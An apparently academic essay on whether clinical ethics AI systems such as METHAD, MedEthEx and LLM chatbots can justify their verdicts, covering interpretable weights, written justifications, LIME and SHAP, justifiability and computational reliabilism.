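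The program learned its rule by inductive logic programming, which searches for if-then clauses that fit a set of examples. If ethicists judge that accepting is preferable to trying again in some case, that judgement is a positive example, and the same pair in reverse order is a negative one. The search starts with a rule that covers everything, adds conditions until the rule excludes all the negative examples, and adds clauses until it covers all the positive ones. The resulting rule is no more specific than the examples require, so it may also apply to other cases. MedEthEx needed only four judged cases and their reversals.

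Under the learned rule, the clinician should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a major improvement in quality of life. Otherwise, the clinician should accept the decision.

In one of the training cases, a man refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him. His decision is fully autonomous, so the clinician should accept it. If he had refused because a fever made him think the nurses were poisoning him, the clinician should try again under the same rule. A doctor can give the man's wife a faithful explanation of either answer in one sentence.

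Anderson and colleagues write that simply assigning linear weights to the duties can't capture the relationships between them. Two cases, leaving beneficence aside, show why:

- The patient's decision is not fully autonomous and some harm threatens. Trying again is better than accepting by 2 points on non-maleficence and worse by 2 on autonomy. The rule says to try again, so non-maleficence must weigh more than autonomy.
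- The decision is fully autonomous and the patient will probably die. Trying again is now better by 4 points on non-maleficence and worse by 3 on autonomy. The rule says to accept, so autonomy must weigh more than non-maleficence, by over a third.

No pair of fixed weights satisfies both conditions. METHAD avoids this problem because its inputs pass through intermediate nodes and S-curves before reaching the output, but this also means that nobody can read its policy directly from the model as a sentence.

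MedEthEx could have such a simple rule because its scope was narrow. Two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of lost benefit make 18 cases. Under the rule, the clinician tries again to persuade the patient in seven cases and accepts the patient's decision in the other 11. An ethicist could check the whole list in an afternoon. By contrast, if each of METHAD's 20 questions had just three possible answers, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations. Anderson and colleagues also chose a dilemma on which ethicists largely agree, and they say that the program can learn a principle only to the extent that ethicists agree. Where no action is preferable, an advisor of this kind can leave the decision to the user.

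The options were also mild. Trying again means more persuasion, never forced treatment, so MedEthEx does not address whether to transfuse the woman against her will. Much of the difficulty also now lies in setting the inputs. If the man's wife believes that the elders of his church put pressure on him, somebody has to decide whether his refusal is still fully autonomous before the rule can be applied.

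Anderson and Anderson's *GenEth* extends the approach to other domains with a program that derives principles through a dialogue with ethicists. Their *GENETH*, another paper on the same program, proposes that the clauses that led a system to choose an action, and the cases behind those clauses, can help to justify the action. This is close to what a casuist would ask for. The doctor could compare the feverish man with an earlier patient whose refusal rested on a false belief, and the man's wife could reply that the two patients differ in a way that matters.

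### How much a refusal counts, and why it should

A weight shows how much a consideration counted in the verdict, but not why it should count. If the husband in the corridor asks why his wife's refusal should matter more than her life, telling him that the link has a weight of −0.7 does not answer his question. The rule from MedEthEx is better because he can at least understand it, but he could still ask why a fully autonomous decision should settle the matter. Anderson and colleagues answer that the decision concerns the patient's own body, and that patients should control what happens to their bodies. This normative reason appears in their article but not in the rule that the program learned.

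A defender of the view could reply that people run out of reasons too. If the husband keeps asking, the members of an ethics committee will also end up saying that autonomy simply matters more here. That is true, but they can usually give a few more reasons first. They can check Beauchamp and Childress's conditions for overriding a principle, such as the lack of a morally better alternative. METHAD judges one proposed treatment at a time, so nobody can tell from its weights whether a better alternative exists. For the man with pneumonia, a committee might suggest waiting until the evening, when he tends to be calmer, and asking him again, an option that can't be inferred from a score of 0.84 in favour of treating him.

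Two training runs can also produce maps that agree about a patient but weigh the principles differently. Each map would accurately show how it reached its own verdict, but they can't both be right about how much a refusal ought to count. Ethicists would have to choose between them, and the justification would come from their reasons for choosing.

### What the names on the nodes mean

Hildt accepts that METHAD is highly interpretable and that users can see which factors influenced its output, but objects that its concepts are "poorly defined". A user who learns that autonomy or the patient's best interest was central to a recommendation still doesn't know what that term means in the particular case, and users from different cultures may understand it differently.

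In one sense, METHAD defines autonomy more exactly than most committees do, since the node's value follows from its incoming links. But a reader may understand the word differently. METHAD takes no account of whether the woman refusing blood is afraid of her brother, while by MedEthEx's standard such pressure would mean that her decision is not fully autonomous. A doctor could read "autonomy" in the output of either program and not realise that the two programs treat her case differently. Similarly, some people would say that a competent patient who wants her eldest son to decide for her is exercising her autonomy, but METHAD turns to surrogates only when the patient's own capacity is impaired.

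Hildt also describes a case in which the node for following the patient's best interest was at almost 1, while autonomy was at about 0.2 and beneficence at about 0.1. Hildt writes that it is unclear how to relate this pattern to the way people would consider the same factors. The pattern looks odd, since one would expect a treatment to be in a patient's best interest largely because it does the patient good. Part of the explanation may be that training rewards only correct outputs, so a node's value can stop matching the name people gave it. This seems to me a bigger threat to the view than vague definitions, because the map would mislead even readers who agree on what the words mean. The developers could test for it by asking ethicists to rate beneficence and autonomy in each case and comparing the ratings with the node values.

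Hildt's other complaint is that it "seems arbitrary" to treat an output of 0.5 or more as support for the treatment. The midpoint of a scale from opposition to support is an understandable place to draw the line, especially as the ethicists' labels used the same scale. But drawing it there treats withholding a treatment that the patient should have had as equally bad as imposing one on somebody who refused it. With the weaker link in the invented map, the woman's score of 0.51 counts as approval of a forced transfusion, but it would not if the line were at 0.7 for patients who refuse. Where the line belongs depends on which error is worse, and nobody can determine that by reading the weights.

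### The objection about justice

Rahimzadeh and colleagues count themselves among the people who build algorithms for ethics, and they don't object to such algorithms in principle. They argue that developers can't set justice aside at any stage, including the design and the pilot. They consider it unethical to omit justice in its "substantive and procedural dimensions", which concern the outcome and the process. As an example of what METHAD leaves out, they point to unequal access to critical care and vaccines during the pandemic. They also want such systems to learn from the values of the patients, families and communities whom the decisions affect, whereas METHAD learned from published cases and its own team's ethicists.

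The map helps these critics in one respect, since any reader can see that it has no node for justice. The same omission would be much harder to spot in a large neural network. But readers can't learn from the map whose judgements shaped the weights, or that a patient's poverty lowered the expected benefit before the doctor entered it.

The critics' own work includes a case where an inspectable rule does supply a reason. They help develop the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS), which supports the committees that decide who may use genetic and health data. DUOS makes participants' consent terms machine-readable and helps the committee check each request against them. If the participants allowed only cancer research and somebody wants to study heart disease, the rule that counts against the request is also a good reason to refuse it, because the participants agreed to that limit. A weight of −0.7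 is not a reason in this way, because no patient agreed to it and the program uses it because it fitted the training cases.

### How the designers reply

Meier and colleagues had already answered part of the objection about justice in their original article, where they write that distributive justice has little relevance in most discussions of individual cases. The procedural part of the objection seems too strong, because they discuss procedural justice at some length and call for a representative set of cases, users who can trace and influence the result, and ways to override or appeal it.

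METHAD's developers respond to worries about culture by saying that hospitals can adapt the map and should use it only where they already consider the four principles appropriate. This answers the complaint that METHAD imposes one moral framework on everybody, but it doesn't address Hildt's point about definitions, because two doctors who both accept respect for autonomy can still disagree about the woman who fears her brother.

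The developers also replied to their commentators in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022). Its abstract on PhilArchive divides the criticisms into those about how the team developed METHAD and those about whether anyone should use systems of this kind. The objections to readable weights belong partly to each group. Further development could add a question about pressure from relatives, or a check that the beneficence node tracks beneficence, but the weights still could not show why a refusal should count.

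Meier still defended readable weights in 2026. METHAD gives its users a high degree of control, and it makes a recommendation where many chatbots only list arguments. But Meier accepts that METHAD offers no verbal justification, and thinks an ideal tool would combine one with a precise score. A program like METHAD could easily print a sentence saying that the patient's refusal outweighed the benefit of treatment. That sentence would be faithful, but it would only put the weights into words. An explanation of why her refusal should prevail would have to come from somewhere other than the map.

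## The view that a machine should state its reasons in words

A second program could write the explanation that the map lacks. *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, by Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, describes a system in which an opaque model makes the decision and a separate algorithm then writes a medical justification for it. The second algorithm only has to supply reasons that a doctor can assess, and it doesn't reconstruct how the model worked.

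The idea comes from a program that identifies birds. When it labels a photo as a Western grebe, a second algorithm adds that the bird has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and red eyes. These features also distinguish it from similar birds such as the Laysan albatross. The classifier may have relied on something else, perhaps the water in the background, but anyone with a field guide can check the features listed.

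Muralidharan and colleagues expect such texts to help doctors notice when the opaque model is wrong. They cite a model that rated people with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia and therefore recommended milder treatment for them. These patients had done better only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If the second algorithm had to justify milder treatment for a patient with asthma, a trained doctor should see that the justification was nonsense and disregard the recommendation.

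This safeguard depends on the second algorithm producing less convincing text when the verdict is wrong, but nothing in the design ensures this. For example, a language model could write that people with asthma seek help sooner and often already take steroids, which sounds reasonable and would hide the error.

Doctors might also reject good recommendations that nobody can yet justify. Lithium stabilises mood, for example, although the reason is poorly understood. This worry is less serious for moral verdicts. Doctors can prescribe lithium because trials show that it works, but no trial could show that overriding a patient's refusal was right, so a moral verdict has little in its favour if nobody can state a reason for it.

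### What doctors owe Hal and Sal

In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) base the demand for reasons on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together. Their first premise is that a medical decision should fit the patient's values and priorities. In one example, Hal and Sal are equally ill with cancer and have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give either of them another six months, with a great deal of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and isn't waiting for anything. Sal's daughter will give birth in six months, and Sal wants to be there. Chemotherapy would plausibly benefit Sal but not Hal, although their prognosis is the same.

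Their doctor therefore owes them different justifications. The doctor should tell Hal that chemotherapy would give him more time, but that he would spend it in pain and has nothing left that he needs it for. The doctor can tell Sal that chemotherapy is her only realistic chance of being at the birth. Her justification, unlike his, depends on a narrow margin. Three weeks plus six months leaves her about three weeks to spare, so if the drugs work slightly less well than expected, she will suffer and still miss the birth. Once somebody has put the reason into words, she can ask how likely that outcome is.

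METHAD could give the two patients different scores, since Sal can move its slider towards length of life. But she can't use the slider to show that the sixth month matters far more to her than the first five. A drug that added four months would score well but be almost worthless to her. Muralidharan and colleagues make this objection to "value-flexible" AI in general, meaning systems that collect the patient's preferences before making a recommendation. Milestones are hard to program, and a questionnaire that covered every possible priority would be too long to use. Priorities also change. A woman may not want six more months of suffering until she learns that her daughter is pregnant.

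The second premise is that patients should be able to understand why a decision fits their values. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years, picks the best option for her and says "Trust me". They object even though the doctor is right and the patient has good grounds for believing so, because the doctor has taken over a decision about her body instead of giving her an explanation she can think through. Patients who understand why a treatment suits them are also more likely to keep to it. The premise needs an exception for people who would rather leave the choice to a doctor they trust, because forcing an explanation on them would disregard their wishes too.

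An opaque recommendation does not provide this understanding. Alice has advanced cancer and months to live, and she hopes to see her granddaughter's birth in six months. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy is the better option, but an algorithm recommends palliative care without giving a reason. The algorithm is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts time in poor health for less than time in good health. Studies show that it does better than doctors on average.

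Bob can't tell from this whether Alice should follow the recommendation. The algorithm may have picked up signs that chemotherapy would cause her severe pain or wouldn't keep her alive until the birth, and either would be a reason for her to change her mind. Or the recommendation may take no account of the birth, in which case she should disregard it. Bob could explain the uncertainty and let her choose between the option he can justify and the one he can't. *Three Observations* finds this solution limited because some patients are unconscious, few are well placed to judge the merits of a new technology, and it makes no sense to ask patients when doctors must decide which of two people to treat.

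In the version of the case with a second algorithm, the recommendation against chemotherapy comes with a written explanation that the treatment would extend Alice's life by only six months and moderately reduce its quality. Bob checks the medical claims. Alice replies that six months is what she needs and that she will put up with the discomfort, so they choose chemotherapy. The explanation helped her even though she rejected the recommendation, much as a readable weight can help a committee that disagrees with a program.

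### Why a faithful explanation may not help

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that showing Alice how the algorithm reached its recommendation is neither necessary nor always sufficient to justify it. Suppose LIME shows that a model recommended palliative care for Hal largely because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data. Even if this explanation is entirely faithful, Hal learns nothing from it about whether palliative care suits him. He might reject the advice because the reason is silly, choose chemotherapy and be worse off.

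Suppose Hal reads a different text, which explains that chemotherapy causes tiredness, nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite, and that few people would accept these for six more months. Hal, who loves food, agrees. He has a justification, although the model never used it.

An obvious objection is that patients will feel alienated from a recommendation if they learn it was made for bad reasons. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that people don't abandon their opposition to slavery when they learn that others oppose it for bad reasons. They add that withholding irrelevant and distracting information from patients isn't paternalistic.

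The comparison works only if Hal can judge the recommendation independently, as people can judge slavery. If his doctor has checked every medical claim in the text, the model's reliance on badminton no longer matters. But if part of the case for palliative care is that the model is usually right, that reliance is evidence that it may be wrong about Hal, and at least his doctor should know about it. The article leaves open whether justification should replace transparency or accompany it. Hal's case suggests that doctors need both, even if patients can often do without transparency.

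### When one model writes both

The two-part design adds a writer to a system that already makes decisions. The article suggests METHAD as a possible base and a language model as the writer. But a language model can also produce both the verdict and the argument in the same text. Each piece of text it generates depends on everything before it, so the argument can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Even then, the same verdict might have followed a quite different argument.

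Mitsuyama and colleagues asked their five models for a yes or no answer first and the reason last, so the printed reasons can't have produced the answers. Some models also generate reasoning before the visible answer, and that reasoning may have influenced it.

People can test a separate scorer on its own, and its verdict stays the same however badly the writer does, but the writer then has to justify whatever verdict it receives. If a single model sets out the arguments first, they can change its answer. Meier doubts that this amounts to moral reasoning. A chatbot's replies may come to match majority opinion on many issues, but on Meier's account they result from predicting likely text and have no causal basis in moral reasons.

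### The woman who refused a caesarean

In the best-known early example, from March 2023, Rahimzadeh and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to analyse the ethics of a woman refusing a caesarean she needed. ChatGPT itself supplied the details of the case. The woman is 36 weeks pregnant and in active labour, and she insists on a vaginal delivery although a complication could endanger both her and the baby.

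The answer had a paragraph on each of the four principles. According to the paragraph on autonomy, an adult with capacity may refuse any treatment, even a recommended one. The paragraph on beneficence covered the obstetrician's duty to promote the welfare of both mother and baby, and the one on justice covered the fair use of resources. For non-maleficence, the advice depended on the medical facts. If avoiding harm required a caesarean, a vaginal delivery "against the woman's wishes" would be unethical. If a vaginal delivery was safe, the obstetrician could respect her refusal. The conclusion repeated this advice and called for a decision in the best interests of both mother and baby.

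When the researchers asked whether she had a moral right to refuse if the baby would die, ChatGPT replied that it could not take a moral position and added that her right was not absolute. Its later advice on managing the case included considering a court order.

Meier judged the treatment of beneficence and justice sound but found two grave mistakes in the rest. The first was to confuse what the patient wants with what is medically indicated. She wants a vaginal delivery, so nobody could perform one against her wishes.

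The second mistake is more serious. The conclusion referred to preventing "harm to the woman or the baby" without distinguishing the two risks. If the complication threatens only the woman, her refusal is like that of the Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, and doctors must respect it. If it also threatens the baby, Meier holds that non-maleficence may outweigh her autonomy. ChatGPT gave the same advice in both cases. It supported her refusal only if a vaginal delivery was safe, so doctors could override her even when she was the only one at risk.

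Meier's view of the second case is contested. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Refusal of C-Section* quotes an ethics committee that could not imagine circumstances in which courts should enforce treatment to protect a fetus, because this would violate the pregnant woman's autonomy. Someone who agrees with the committee might respect the refusal in both cases. The justifications would still have to differ, because only one needs to explain why the danger to the baby doesn't change the answer.

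ChatGPT's answer may have merged the two cases because the phrase is so common. Most women in labour want whatever is safest for themselves and the baby, so people who write about childbirth seldom need to separate the two risks. A model that predicts likely text would tend to join them too. Similarly, METHAD had trouble with informed refusals because its training data contained so few of them. But METHAD's error was a score that any ethicist would find too high. ChatGPT's error was harder to notice because it lay in the word "or", a few paragraphs below a firm statement of the woman's right to refuse.

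Small changes to the question also affected the argument. *Unreliable LLM Bioethics Assistants*, a reply to the study, reports that replacing "needed" with "necessary" in the prompt shifted the emphasis from the woman's autonomy towards protecting the unborn, and "her fetus" became "the child". "Needed" and "necessary" mean the same thing to an obstetrician, so the new wording did not change the case.

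### What newer evaluations found

ChatGPT's 2023 answer is now mainly of historical interest. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, tested eight models between July and September 2025 on questions about assisted reproduction drawn from Chinese regulations. An automated scorer first checked the answers to the 906 open-ended questions for unsafe or misleading advice, then checked whether the remaining answers cited a relevant law, regulation or ethical principle.

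| Model | Answers with a relevant citation | Unsafe or misleading answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 736 (81%) | 3.75% |
| Jingyiqianxun | 311 (34%) | 6.07% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 157 (17%) | 4.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 86 (9%) | 29.91% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 76 (8%) | 12.58% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 33 (4%) | 17.88% |
| Doubao | 25 (3%) | 17.77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7 (1%) | 16.00% |

Most of the models were poor at citing sources, but the largest cited a relevant norm in four answers out of five, so Xu and colleagues' description of performance as "universally poor" is too strong. The scorer was about 89% accurate on this measure, which is good enough to support a gap that wide. The low scores are still striking because the standard was lenient, accepting international norms as well as Chinese ones, and because the models could recite specific regulations when asked directly.

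Models that scored well could still make absurd mistakes. In one scenario, an infertile couple wanted the wife's brother to donate sperm, and one of the best-performing models encouraged them.

More recent models usually recommend the right action but are less reliable at giving the right reasons for it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 107 scenarios from medicine, law, finance and national security. They scored the recommended action separately from the stated justification. On average, 95.9% of the actions were appropriate by professional standards. The share of answers that invoked the correct professional framework ranged from 25.6% to 76.9% across models. Three of the tested models did the scoring.

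Many of the other answers could have cited a general value such as honesty, which may not settle the matter. Medical guidance allows a doctor to withhold information if disclosing it would cause the patient serious harm. A lawyer owes honesty first to the court, even at the client's expense. A doctor who reads only that "honesty requires disclosure" can't tell whether the model's answer accounts for the medical exception.

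Patients may not miss the citations, though. "You would lose your appetite, and you love food" is a good reason for Hal even without a citation. Citations matter more to the doctor or committee that has to check the text. Low citation scores are therefore a bigger problem for advice to professionals than for the justification that Muralidharan and colleagues think patients are owed.

The written reasons also depend on instructions that patients never see. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models either no ethical policy or one of three: the AMA's principles, the World Health Organization's (WHO) guidance on AI for health, or a simple instruction to do no harm. Other models then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on the four principles. The scores for autonomy and justice changed most. On clinical dilemmas, the WHO guidance raised one model's justice score from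 1.36 to 1.70, but it lowered all four of another model's scores, including autonomy from 1.52 to 1.26. If two hospitals used the same model with different policies, the reasons it gave a patient could therefore differ in how much they considered her wishes.

Yang and colleagues also scored whether the advice rested on guidelines, principles or evidence. This was one of three equal parts of the beneficence score, which averaged 1.89 without any policy, so the average for this part can't have been much below 1.65. That looks far better than most of the results on reproductive ethics. The difference may be partly because general evidence was enough here, or because the models scored one another generously.

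### Joining a number to an argument

Meier's ideal tool would combine a precise score with a verbal justification. Many chatbots give no verdict, often because their makers' content policies discourage firm ethical advice. However, when Mitsuyama and colleagues required a yes or no, they got one in 897 of 900 attempts. Until this combined tool exists and is more accurate, Meier would use both kinds of system for teaching and leave real decisions to people.

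The proposal needs a way to connect the written reasons to the score. If a language model writes both, the score is just more text, and nobody can inspect a calculation that makes 0.13 a stronger objection than 0.20. If METHAD calculates the score and a language model explains it, the explanation may not reflect the calculation. With the weaker link in the invented map, the woman who refuses blood gets a score of 0.51, which favours transfusing her. Given that score, the model could write a moving paragraph about her youth and excellent chances, making the error harder to spot.

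One solution would be to require the text to name a change in the facts that would reverse the verdict. The doctor could then enter that change and check whether the verdict reverses. If the text attributes the score of 0.13 to a competent refusal, the score should rise when the patient's capacity is set to 0, and in the invented map it rises to 0.95. A text that cited the risks of the transfusion would fail this test, because the harm entered for her is already 0. Readers should also be able to estimate the score from the text well enough to tell 0.51 from 0.97, because otherwise the text loses the precision that the number was meant to provide.

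This would show only that the words describe the score. The text also needs to answer the husband's question of why his wife's refusal should count for so much, and METHAD has no number to check that answer against.

### The charge of rationalisation

Critics can object that a text written to defend a settled verdict is a rationalisation. People distrust such arguments because the speaker could have defended the opposite conclusion just as easily. Language models sometimes defend both conclusions. In the study by Mitsuyama and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer at least once across three identical runs in nine of the 60 cases. It gave a reason for every answer, so in those nine cases it produced reasons for both yes and no.

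Defenders of this view reply that people can judge an argument on its merits, whatever its origin. A barrister's argument may be sound even though she would have argued the other side for a different client. Muralidharan and colleagues hold that a patient needs a valid chain of reasoning to the recommendation, whether or not the algorithm used it. Whether a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer is a separate question that researchers can test.

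The reply is a stronger defence of the reason than of the verdict. If a system can write a persuasive case for either answer, a persuasive case is weak evidence that its answer is right. Courts deal with this by hearing both sides, and a hospital could likewise ask for the strongest case against each verdict. The 2024 article suggests that the second algorithm might offer several justifications, but they would all support the same recommendation. One text arguing for palliative care and another for chemotherapy would have served Alice better.

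Judging an argument on its merits also requires someone who can see its flaws. Alice could reject the case for palliative care because she knew about her granddaughter, and Bob could check the survival figures. But a specialist in medical ethics pointed out that an answer had treated a danger to the patient and a danger to her baby as the same thing, which neither Alice nor Bob would necessarily have noticed. A hospital could have an ethicist read every text, but it would lose much of the time and money the program was supposed to save.

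## The view that people must supply the justification

Some philosophers think people must justify a program's verdicts because the program cannot do so itself. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people can trust an algorithm nobody understands, as long as it is reliable and they can give good moral reasons for the decisions it leads to. They say anyone who asks for an explanation of an algorithm's decision expects a motivating reason, which the usual methods of explaining opaque models cannot provide. But the person affected by the decision needs a normative reason, which people can supply afterwards without knowing what happened inside the model.

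Babic and colleagues compare justifying an algorithm's decision to reviewing a case on appeal. In US federal courts, an appeal judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. The trial judge may be a former prosecutor who is too favourable to the police, but the appeal judge reviews her written reasons, not her motives. The comparison is imperfect, as they admit, because an appeal reviews reasons that have already been given. A score of 0.13 comes with no written reasons, so the hospital would have to write them before anyone could review them.

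### How LIME and SHAP work

The claim that explanations fail to deliver motivating reasons is mainly about two methods, LIME and SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of a case, runs them through the opaque model and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. Copies that resemble the original case count for more, so the method looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

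$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *f* is the opaque model, *x* is the original case, *z* is an altered copy of it, and *z′* is a simplified description of that copy. *D* is the distance between *x* and *z*, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls as that distance grows.

The invented map from the worked example can stand in for the opaque model. The man with dementia who refuses antibiotics and the woman who refuses blood have the same inputs except for capacity, which is 0.6 for him and 1 for her. With everything else fixed, the map returns these scores:

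| Capacity | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

We can explain the man's score of 0.30 by fitting a straight line to three points, the man himself and two altered copies of him with capacities of 0.5 and 0.7, where each copy counts half as much as the original. The best fit is 0.345 − 2.1 × (capacity − 0.6), so each extra 0.1 of capacity lowers his score by 0.21. This is fairly accurate near the man's own capacity, but at full capacity the line gives −0.495, which is outside the scale.

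For the woman, altered copies with capacity set to 0.8 and 0.9 produce an almost flat line, on which changing capacity by 0.1 changes the score by only 0.01. Her doctor would conclude that her capacity hardly mattered, although her score would be 0.95 without it. In Ribeiro and colleagues' own examples, the method removes some features altogether by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a picture. If it removed the woman's capacity in the same way, it would give capacity a large weight. Whether capacity appears to matter therefore depends on how much the copies differ from her case.

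Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule for sharing out gains and costs from game theory. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a shared taxi that costs $20. If Alice books it, she pays $10 and Bob's joining adds $10. If Bob books it, he pays $15 and Alice's joining adds $5. Averaging over the two orders, Alice's share is $7.50 and Bob's is $12.50. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the passengers and the change in its output as the fare. The share of input *i* is

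$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where *M* is the number of inputs, *S* runs over every set of the other inputs, and *f*(*S*) is the output expected when only the inputs in *S* are known. Twenty inputs have over a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the shares. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division meets certain reasonable conditions, one of which is that the shares add up to the difference between the starting value and the output.

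In a simplified version for the woman, an unknown capacity or refusal counts as 0, and the score starts at 0.99. Adding her capacity lowers it to 0.95, and adding her refusal then lowers it to 0.13. The reverse order gives nearly the same steps, so capacity and refusal each get a share of −0.43. The shares add up to the right total, but they don't show that neither fact lowers the score much without the other. A refusal counts heavily against the transfusion only when the patient has capacity. A reader who sees −0.43 beside "capacity" might think that capacity by itself counts against the transfusion.

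### Is the result a rationalization?

Babic and colleagues call a LIME explanation a rationalization. In their example, an opaque model rejects Steve's loan application. LIME builds a linear model that would also reject him, and the bank tells him he would have got the loan with a higher income. For another applicant, Stacey, the linear model would have different coefficients, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point can't follow it everywhere. The man with dementia and the woman are in the same position as Steve and Stacey. Babic and colleagues say their comments also apply to SHAP.

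I think the charge is only partly fair. People who rationalize choose a reason that makes them look good, but LIME can turn up embarrassing ones. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. In one post, the words that affected the classification included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These words had a real and improper influence on the program's output, which accuracy figures alone would not have revealed.

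The results are less trustworthy when they vary for no known reason. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME samples altered copies of a case, which makes its explanations uncertain, although Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this. Sampling could account for some of the variation in the Alzheimer's study that Hildt discusses, where the highlighted brain regions differed between networks. Running LIME repeatedly on one network and one scan would show how much variation sampling causes.

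Hildt also describes an "interpretability gap". A heat map shows that a region affected the output but not why, so clinicians fill in the reason from their own knowledge and may wrongly assume that the network works as they do. Doctors could do the same with a moral verdict. If an explanation marks a patient's age of 84 as the main factor against surgery, her doctor may assume the reason is the risk of the anaesthetic. But the program may have learned that committees give up sooner on old people, in which case the doctor would be rationalizing its verdict.

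### Tom's place in the queue

Babic and colleagues imagine a patient, Tom, who needs a kidney and asks why an algorithm has put him low in the queue. A list of weights from LIME would not tell him what caused the algorithm's ranking. It would not show that his place is fair either, because LIME doesn't reliably track moral considerations. To justify his place, people would have to consider how much he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how well he would cope with surgery, and how his expected years of good health compare with other patients'. They might also insist that race and religion never count, whatever the consequences.

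Full transparency would not by itself justify an algorithm's judgements. Suppose the algorithm is simple and sensible except that it cuts the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. People who understood it perfectly would trust it less. Yet people trust paracetamol because trials support its use and regulators have approved it, even though nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. This idea has begun to reach policy. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, a 2026 paper on Singapore, suggests evaluating medical AI by its justifiability where nobody can explain it.

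This view suits ranking patients for organ transplants better than it suits advising on a single patient, as a program like METHAD does. Once people have justified the ranking criteria, an algorithm can apply them to thousands of patients faster than people could by hand. But METHAD's score of 0.13 and the weights behind it don't explain why the woman's refusal is binding, so they can't give a reason to a doctor who lacks one, and a doctor who already has one hardly needs the score. The verdict could still be useful as a prompt to think again when it contradicts the doctor's view.

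### Why not let a machine write the justification?

Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate justification, at least at present, mainly because values don't follow from facts. A model can learn what people have decided or prefer, but these facts don't determine which ethical principle should take priority. Even if there are objective moral truths, nobody has a "moral microscope" to observe them with, so developers tend to substitute majority opinion. Babic and colleagues criticise the Moral Machine project for asking people whom a self-driving car should save and drawing moral conclusions from the most common answers, since popular support doesn't make a practice right, as the example of slavery shows.

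This is a good argument against training a program on votes and calling its output right. It is weaker against a program that drafts reasons for people to judge, because a doctor can reject a bad draft without believing that the program has any insight into morality. Savulescu also co-wrote the proposal for a second algorithm that writes justifications for patients. The two positions are compatible if the machine only drafts the reasons and a person has to endorse them before anyone acts on them. People can't observe moral facts either, so their advantage may be that they can revise their principles when a case shows those principles to be mistaken, and that others can blame them if they get it wrong. Babic and colleagues hold that the people responsible for an unjustified algorithmic decision are blameworthy.

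### Reliability instead of explanation

Doctors' trust in paracetamol suggests a simpler defence of opaque systems, that they work. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the theory that people may believe an algorithm's results if the algorithm is a reliable process that mostly yields trustworthy results. For example, if a program for calculating chemotherapy doses has proved reliable, medical staff have good reason to believe that the next dose it calculates is right.

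The theory gives four indicators of reliability:

- Verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of how people built it.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- The judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma think this is a better basis for trust than an explanation from a second algorithm. If the second algorithm is also opaque, a doctor faces the same problem of finding a reason to believe its heat map. They still accept transparency as a further indicator of reliability.

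However, they hold that reliability justifies only belief, and that doctors need further justification before they act. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the algorithm, but they can't determine from the data which course is right.

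In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues replied that belief and action are not always easy to separate. They imagine an opaque program that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on an assumption about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life, and neither doctor nor patient can check this. A program can also become unreliable. It may correctly learn to treat living near a toxic factory as a sign of serious cancer, and still do so years after the factory has closed. Patients may then have unnecessary surgery, which Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma answered that their list of indicators is open to additions, and that doctors must be able to judge whether a system's outputs are reasonable.

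A reliable system may also fail to improve people's decisions. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a program that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time with its help and 55.5% without it, because they usually kept their own answer when the program disagreed.

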